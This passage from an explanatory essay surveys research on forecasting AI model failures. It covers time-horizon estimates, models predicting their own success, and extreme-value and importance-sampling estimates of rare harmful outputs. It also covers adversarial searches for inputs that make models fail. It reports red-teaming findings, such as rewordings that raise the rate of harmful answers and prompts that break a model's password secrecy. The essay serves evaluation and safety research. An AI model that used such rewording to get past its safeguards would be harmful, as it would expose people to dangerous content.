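which is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

This model also gives the horizon for any other level of reliability. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If the 50% horizon is one hour, you could expect 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

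Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate implies. Kwa and colleagues found that they were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, rather than 3.1 times. The gap is widest for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes on its original suite. Even the lower end of the confidence interval for the 50% horizon, 109 minutes, would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

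Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts a new analysis that fits the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted values of k for models cluster around 0.6. At that value, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 44 minutes. That is closer to 27 minutes but still too long.

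### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

Ord noted in 2025 that mixing tasks with different constant failure rates would also make the overall rate appear to fall, so the shortfall doesn't have to mean that failure becomes less likely as a model works. A calculation with invented groups shows that such a mix could account for the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. It assumes that at every length, a third of tasks are hard for the model, with a half-life of 24 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 700 minutes.

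| Human time | One constant rate | METR's curve through 27 and 289 minutes | Hard third | Easy two thirds | All tasks in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% | 46% | 97% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% | 18% | 94% | 69% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% | 0% | 62% | 41% |

The mixture stays within about two points of METR's curve, although the failure rate within each group never changes. Success falls quickly at first because the model fails more and more of the hard tasks, then slowly because its remaining successes are on easy tasks. Many other mixtures would also fit, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

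In this example, the 80% figure is misleading for someone with a particular 27-minute task. Their chance of success is either 97% or 46%, and they can't tell which from the task's length.

Evidence suggests that tasks of similar length do differ this much. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Failures are concentrated in particular tasks, as in Humanity's First Exam.

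There is disagreement about how far these differences lower the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from one picked at random. For a leading model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, he put the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for typical tasks and about 5 minutes for random ones. In the comments on his post, someone from METR's side gave METR's estimate as 42 minutes, presumably on the newer suite, and argued that it was meant to apply to random tasks.

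The gap between 5 and 42 minutes may come from the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A statistician who works with METR suggested that Moss had treated errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty. The statistician had heard that only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time, for tasks that had both. His own analysis, which handled tasks with estimated times separately from those with measured times, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

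METR's 80% figures have another weakness. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

Estimates for higher reliability are weaker still. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. METR says that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and that almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, no model could reach 99% at any length.

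### What repeated attempts add

Zhao proves that success rates at different lengths can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, however many tasks are tested. But repeated attempts at the same task can help. If each task has its own constant failure rate, succeeding in both of two attempts at the same 30-minute task should be as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task, because both involve 60 minutes of exposure to failure. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If the failure rate falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second half of a 60-minute task than in a new 30-minute attempt, so the two 30-minute successes should be less likely than the single 60-minute success.

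Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the original data, he found evidence of a rising rate, even when he compared only attempts from separate batches to avoid counting failures that a shared technical fault might have caused. In the newer data, however, the result disappeared for all ten leading models when he included only tasks that people had been timed on.

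A rising failure rate could mean that mistakes compound as a model works. It could also mean that longer tasks are harder for models in ways that human time doesn't capture. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't distinguish these explanations. An experiment could distinguish them by giving a model the first 10, 20 and 40 minutes of one task as separate tasks and repeating each many times.

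### Asking the model

A model might predict its own success, since its internal values contain information that a rubric or a measure of how long the task takes can't capture. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by training language models to estimate, from the question alone, their chance of answering correctly. The estimates were good on the kind of question used in training. They carried over partly to new kinds of question, but were poorly calibrated there.

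In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed.

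*No Answer Needed* (2025) used linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on its internal values after it had received the question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia predicted success on other factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did, but they did poorly on mathematical reasoning. Like the assessors that use a question's text, the probes are less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task.

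Confidence is also a poor guide when the model doesn't detect that anything is wrong. Bhatia's puzzle model was almost certain of its first mistakes, and a model that misreads a picture may be just as confident in its misreading. This limits any system that relies on a model to pass difficult cases to a person.

Of these predictors, the demand ratings have the best evidence of working under distribution shift, since Zhou and colleagues tested them on whole benchmarks that the assessor had not seen. Time horizons can be wrong by a factor of 40 or more in a new field, and models' own estimates lose much of their calibration. But these results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be compared directly.

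### Why good average predictions miss the worst failures

An assessor can be well calibrated without identifying the instances on which a model will fail. OpenAI's o1 got 84.3% of Zhou and colleagues' instances right. An assessor that gave every instance an 84.3% chance of success would have no calibration error on that set, but its discrimination would be 0.5, no better than chance. The real assessor for o1 had a calibration error of only 0.015 on new benchmarks, but in 29% of pairs of one success and one failure, it gave the failure the higher chance of success.

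The same problem occurs within any group of instances that get the same prediction. If an assessor gives 1,000 instances each a 95% chance of success and the model fails on 50 of them, the prediction was right on average, but it doesn't show whether the failures were random slips, like Model A's, or fixed weak spots, like Model B's.

For this reason, demand ratings are likely to miss some of the strangest failures. The car-wash question needs only everyday knowledge and a little reasoning, so it would presumably get low ratings on most of the scales, and an assessor would predict that strong models answer it correctly. None of the 18 scales directly measures how much the short distance misleads a model, although the ratings for unusualness and for identifying relevant information might capture some of it.

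A rough calculation suggests that even a useful assessor would miss many failures. It assumes that failures are rare and that the assessor's scores for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. With a discrimination of 0.84, the value for familiar tasks, checking the 10% of instances with the lowest predicted chance of success would catch about 55% of the failures. With 0.75, the value measured on new benchmarks, it would catch about 37%.

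Assessors learn from examples of failure, so they also get harder to train as models improve. o1 failed on about 2,500 of the 16,108 instances. A model that was right 98% of the time would fail on only about 320, spread over 63 tasks. If a failure happened once in a million attempts, the set would probably contain no examples of it, so an assessor would have nothing to learn from.

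## Can rare failures be forecast from a small test?

A model that handles a billion requests a day would produce a one-in-a-million failure about 1,000 times daily. Before release, developers have to estimate the rate of such failures from tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What a test without failures proves

A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass 1,000 independent tests in a row only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). If a model does pass all 1,000, statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. After n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

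Counting failures doesn't show how far below that bound the probability lies. Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

Each test also has to be a separate draw from the tasks people will give the model. Suppose a developer runs 100 questions ten times each and sees no failures. If the model's failures are random slips, like Model A's, this is as good as 1,000 tests. If they are fixed weak spots, like Model B's, the repeats add nothing, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

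### Elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each input is to cause a failure. An input's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a randomly sampled answer from the model shows a given behavior. If p is one in 100 for one dangerous request and one in a billion for another, the model might refuse both when each is tried once, and the two would look equally safe.

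A tester can measure p by sampling many answers and counting how often the behavior appears, but this is slow when p is small. If the behavior is one exact sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens, which takes a single run. Jones and colleagues mostly did this, using a fixed sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers, which misses answers that give the same information in other words.

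### Extending a straight line

The more inputs people send, the higher the highest p among them will be. To forecast how fast it rises, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given level falls in a nearly straight line at the top end:

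log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, and a is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. If Q(n) is the score that one input in n exceeds, then S is 1/n at that score, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper has log n − b in its last step, which doesn't follow from the equation before it. A score Q corresponds to a probability of p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

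The formula implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of inputs | −log p of the worst input | Its score ψ | Its p |
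|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 tested inputs once, it would almost certainly not fail at all. Yet the forecast is that one of the next 100,000 inputs will fail about once in 60 attempts. (With the sign as printed in the paper, the forecast for that input would be 99.6%.)

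Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three kinds of risk.

| Risk | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest p among n inputs | 1.7% for 100,000 inputs |
| Behavior frequency | The share of inputs whose p is above a threshold | About one in 2.6 million for a threshold of 10% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n inputs once | About 10% for 100,000 inputs |

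Aggregate risk can be high even when no single input is dangerous. If each of a million inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

Extreme value theory also allows tails of other shapes. Jones and colleagues argue for this shape partly by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls predictably as developers add computing power. They suggest that taking the worst of more and more inputs is a little like running more steps of optimization. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for it depends on how well the forecasts work.

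### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

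The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 requests cut the typical error factor almost fivefold.

For a more realistic check, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. When no request in the test had a p above 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time.

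The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, because Jones and colleagues had to measure them to check the forecasts. They expect the method to work for billions of requests. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as they tried, and any bend in the line would make the forecast less accurate with each step.

### Importance sampling

A forecast based on elicitation probabilities needs accurate measurements of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much sampling this can take. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the same model, more than three million in total, 74% of the requests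 got at least one harmful answer.

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. Instead of waiting for the original model to fail, the tester samples from an altered version that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. Each answer gets a weight:

weight = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the total number of answers. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so 20% of the time, with each harmful answer 2,000 times as likely. Out of 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

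The method can give bad estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. If the altered model almost never gives the harmful answer that the original is most likely to give, most estimates will be too low. Occasionally that answer will appear, and its very large weight will make the estimate far too high. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the altered model close to the original and use some of the requests to find the version whose estimates vary least.

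Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could check this only where ordinary sampling had found at least one harmful answer in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to five in a trillion, which ordinary sampling could not confirm. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outside testers can't use it on Claude or GPT models.

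Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to measure the effect of wording. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways that weren't meant to trick the model being tested. The rewrites often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

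The highest of 25 estimates will be high partly by luck, but new samples confirmed that most of the effect was real. In 100 sampled answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and 61% with the worst rewrite. An accurate p for one wording therefore does not reliably predict the worst case across wordings.

To predict the risk from new requests, Angell and colleagues use the share F of tested requests whose p is no higher than some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new requests is above the threshold is

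1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of requests are above a given threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests is above it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. These predictions fitted well when the researchers calculated F from a test of 30% of the rewrites and checked them against the rest. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every new request was a rewording of one in the test. Unlike a fitted line, this formula also can't forecast a p higher than the highest in the test.

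### Estimates from a model's internals

Angell and colleagues hold the input fixed and ask how often a random answer is bad. Wu and Hilton instead use greedy decoding and ask how often a random input produces a particular token. They used very small models (one to four layers) so that they could find the true probabilities by running about four billion random inputs. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then estimated those probabilities with each method from about 65,000 runs.

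Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs, favoring tokens that make the rare output more likely. Two others record the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from those, without searching for a bad input.

The better of these two splits the model's final internal vector into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose an output appears only when both parts take an unusual value, and each part does so once in 10,000 runs. Both should be unusual together about once in 100 million runs, so the output will almost certainly not appear in a test of 65,000 runs. But each part's unusual value will appear six or seven times. Combining every first part with every second part gives about four billion artificial examples, of which roughly 43 will produce the output, or about one in 100 million. But if the two parts tend to be unusual at the same time, the estimate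 will be too low.

Importance sampling worked best, followed by the splitting method. The simplest method, fitting a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same number for every output.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolating from internal values, because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate because the function behaves as if it picked strings at random. A real model could have a failure whose triggering input is just as hard to find.

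Scoring such estimates takes some care. If the true probability is 10^−8, estimates of 10^−6 and 10^−10 are both nearly perfect by squared error, although one would cause a false alarm and the other false confidence. Wu and Hilton use

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. The high estimate gets a loss of 3.6 and the low one 94. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops a family of scoring rules for the same purpose.

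These experiments differ greatly from everyday use. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and the output was a single token, which a developer could filter out. Failures that matter usually involve a whole answer or a series of actions.

### When the line bends

The straight-line forecast did worse in an independent test than in the original test, according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, and defined p as the chance that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest p was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose for its large error, it was about 60 times too low. They divided the prompts at random into a test set and a larger set, so a change in the kind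 of prompt doesn't explain the error.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. One is chance, because a line through ten points depends heavily on which inputs happened to be in the test. When the line is fitted in the usual way, this chance variation tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

The second source is a tail that curves. In the earlier example, −log p shrank by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of inputs. If it halved with each of the next two increases, the worst of 100,000 inputs would have a p of 10%. If it shrank by only a sixth each time, p would be 0.17%. Both curves fit the two tested points, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 60.

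The third source of error is a rare kind of input that the test misses, which makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of missing all of these, while a set of 891 will usually contain at least one. No formula can correct for this if the scores on common inputs carry no information about the rare ones.

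Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that the line fitted to a small test predicts the worst scores in a larger set. This cut the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and the training itself requires scores for a large set of inputs.

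### Does the test match actual use?

All of these forecasts are for inputs from the same source as the test. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest attacks and the later prompts from stronger ones, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that, with enough inputs, two sources that are almost identical by standard measures can have very different worst cases.

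Developers can reduce this problem by testing on realistic conversations. OpenAI tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates measured after release. In six of nine categories of forbidden content, they were better than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate rates, since forecasts that were all ten times too low would still correlate perfectly. Because the method counts failures, it also becomes less precise as they get rarer, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

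Testing on realistic conversations doesn't help forecast failures when someone adapts their requests to the model's answers, which Jones and colleagues assume nobody does. A person who can try 25 wordings and keep the one that works isn't drawing requests at random, and deliberate searches for bad inputs can go well beyond rewording.

The forecasts also need a judge, usually another model, that can recognize a failure. If the judge detects only half of all failures, 1,000 tests with no detected failures give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%. False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, about 99% of the flagged answers will be fine.

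False alarms could also have inflated Angell and colleagues' finding that 74% of requests eventually got a harmful answer. If a judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests when each was answered 10,000 times. The researchers acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they did not correct the 74% for them.

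### Do the methods work for ordinary errors?

Most of this research is about harmful answers, but the mathematics applies to any behavior that a judge can recognize. For some ordinary errors, p is easier to measure. If a question has one short correct answer and the model answers immediately, p is one minus the probability of that answer, which takes a single run to calculate. If the model reasons first, its answer depends on the reasoning it has written, so measuring p requires repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues explain how to adapt importance sampling to reasoning models but do not test the method.

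Importance sampling was tested on two failures that occur with harmless questions: making things up and agreeing too readily with the user. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for any number of answers. It helped less with invented facts than with excessive agreement, because the models made things up so often that ordinary sampling also worked well. The test used only two small models and 20 leading questions for each failure.

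Eshra and colleagues estimate how often models write far too much or repeat themselves. They start with random prompts and keep those that get the longest answers. Then they generate similar prompts, again keep those with the longest answers, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent the top 0.1%. If 30% of those exceed the length limit, the probability for a random prompt is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

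This method needs only a model's answers, so Eshra and colleagues could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models, with as few as 200 answers. But they made their prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, rather than using requests from users. They warn that the results compare models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often users would see the problem.

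*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents similar tools for any measurable property of a model's output. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments mainly measure how readable the text is, using a model trained on simple stories.

None of these studies forecasts wrong answers to ordinary questions, and the straight-line method may not work well for them. It works when inputs come gradually closer to failure, so that near misses in the test can be used to predict worse cases later. Ordinary errors can be more abrupt. Bhatia's puzzle model was nearly flawless on random boards but failed on almost finished ones, and it isn't clear that its probabilities on the random boards could have been used to predict those failures.

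Suppose a model almost always fails on one question in 10,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each of the rest. A test of 1,000 questions will miss the weak spot about 90% of the time. When it does, every question in the test will have the same failure probability, so there will be no upward trend to extend, and a forecaster might expect about one failure in a million uses when there would be about 100. The simple 3/n bound would allow for up to 3,000, which is far too many, but the range includes the true number.

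## How can the worst inputs be found?

Random tests usually miss rare weak spots, but testers can improve their odds by choosing questions more likely to make the model fail. They can vary a question the model already answers correctly, look for what its known errors have in common, or have another model write tests and learn from the results.

If a search finds a question on which a model fails nine times in ten, the model's worst case is at least that bad. If the search finds nothing, the worst question may still be one that nobody tried. Statistical forecasts don't rule out such a question either, because a model that rarely fails on random inputs can still fail every time on one particular input.

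### Changing the details of a question

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates. One template asks how long a cook needs to peel and sauté some shrimp. If she has n shrimp, peels a of them per minute, and sautés b at a time in t minutes, the answer is

time = n/a + (n/b) × t

Peeling 90 shrimp at 6 per minute takes 15 minutes, and three batches of 30 at 10 minutes each take another 30, so the answer is 45 minutes. A program can change the names, foods and numbers in the question and calculate the new answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each question and tested 25 models. In a second test, they added a detail that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer.

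| | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In one math question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

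### Were the drops real?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disputed the statistical evidence that models do worse when the names and numbers in a problem are changed. A score of 87 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%, so even Gemma's drop to 79.1% could be due to chance. By their test, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the changed problems, and one did better.

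They also noticed that one template used larger numbers than its original question. The original had 62 toys, while the template allowed 100 to 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and accounted for each variant sharing a template with its original. Eight models showed a significant change, where chance would produce about one. The variants had larger numbers overall than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models. The causes also differed between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code to do the arithmetic, while Gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples in its prompt listed the known quantities first.

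Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a question will answer it correctly whatever names it contains, so any variation suggests a lack of understanding. The average drop matters less for finding the worst case. A model that solves 49 of a question's 50 variants loses only two percentage points, but the variant it fails may be a weak spot. Repeating that variant would show whether the failure was random.

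The drop from irrelevant details was significant for every model, but the details may not all have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions weren't public, so Opus wrote 945 new distracting details. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of them were irrelevant. One rejected detail was that a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

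Ambiguity therefore explains much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it, since most people would probably still count Oliver's small kiwis. A language model also filtered the questions, and it may have rejected some because they misled it in the same way as the models under test. A second model, Opus, would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the drop was no larger on the questions it selected.

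### Harder variations for newer models

Changing names and numbers in grade-school math problems now reveals little about models' weaknesses. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.3 percentage points lower on 1,000 problems changed this way. Researchers have therefore started using harder problems and more unusual changes.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 18 models on altered versions of all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. Four versions renamed the variables, for example with misleading names or random letters. A fifth changed the mathematical setting but kept the plan of the proof. Renaming the variables lowered scores only a little, while changing the setting lowered them much more, even for the strongest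 models.

Some of the new settings may just be harder. For example, the answer to a problem about a buoy made of two cones is 2√5/5, but the answer to the one-cone version is the root of a cubic equation. Five copies of o3, an OpenAI model, also had to approve each new version unanimously, twice in a row. Hao and colleagues calculate that this would let a flawed problem through less than once in ten billion times. Their calculation assumes the copies make independent mistakes, but copies of one model tend to share weak spots, so the check is weaker than that figure suggests. The researchers did check a tenth of the accepted versions by hand.

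The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) keeps each problem the same but changes the layout of its text in 13 ways. Accuracy on AIME problems fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini did much worse on one layout than its average suggests. On the 2024 problems, it scored 65% when the text followed a vertical "snake" pattern, compared with 99% when the pattern was horizontal. People might also struggle to read such text, so the models may be failing at reading more than at mathematics.

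Ordinary changes to a problem can still lower a model's accuracy on it. In an example from the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rephrasing. The organizers hand-picked their examples, so the examples show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

### Searching for the hardest variant

Testing random variants can easily miss a weak spot. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for the failures instead. They first collect a model's correct answers to variants of one template. Then they measure how far its answer to a new variant is from these, in wording or in the model's internal values. An answer far from all the correct ones is more likely to be wrong. For one Llama model, the distance in internal values was larger for a wrong answer than for a right one 74 to 80% of the time.

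The search starts with one version of the question and tries replacements for one detail at a time, such as the number of shrimp. It filters the candidates with a quick estimate of difficulty, then uses a slower, more accurate estimate to choose which to keep for the next round. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on the variants found this way as on random ones. The seven models tested were from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, so newer models may lose less accuracy. Some of the variants may also be hard only because they involve harder arithmetic.

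All of these methods need a known answer or a way to calculate it. When there isn't one, testers can check a relationship between two answers. For example, a model should give a movie review the same rating after a change that doesn't affect the review's meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of this kind on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relationships. The models violated them 18% of the time on average. Some of the violations were false alarms, because a small change in wording can alter the meaning.

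### Finding what failures have in common

A tester who has collected errors can look for a property they share. One way is to have a language model describe the skill each question requires, then use software to group questions with similar descriptions. The tester picks out the groups with the most failures, and a language model describes what the questions in each group have in common.

*EvalTree* (2025) calls a list of such descriptions a weakness profile. One of its examples is "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". The user sets how low accuracy must be for a group to count as a weakness.

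Describing a weak group in words lets people write new questions that fit the description. They need new questions because some groups will look weak by chance. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing on each of 1,000 questions, and software sorts the questions into 100 groups of ten. There is about a 69% chance that at least one group will contain three or more failures, even though no group is harder than the others.

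To test the description "counting objects that partly hide one another", a tester could make 50 new pictures with overlapping objects and 50 without. If the model fails on 20 of the first set and two of the second, the description matches a real weakness. If it fails on two of each, the original group of failures was probably a coincidence. A description can also be too broad. If the model miscounts only overlapping objects, a test of "counting" in general will have a lower failure rate because it includes questions the model gets right.

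Grouping works only on questions somebody has already asked. If a collection contains nothing like the car-wash question, grouping its errors won't reveal that weakness.

### Having a model invent the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", make up tasks for another, the "subject". The process repeats four steps:

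1. The scientist looks at a random selection of earlier tasks and results.
2. It writes a new type of task as a computer program, with instructions and a way of scoring answers, and adjusts the difficulty after seeing how easily the subject solves it.
3. It discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones.
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the result goes into the collection.

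With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. They fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but made a mistake in a sequence of three arithmetic operations. About 20% of the proposed tasks were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks to find.

In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks they reviewed to be clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though less on very difficult tasks, and the scoring was slightly too generous. If the remaining 7.8% were faulty and the same rate held across all 1,330 tasks, about 100 tasks would be faulty, which could account for many of a strong model's apparent failures.

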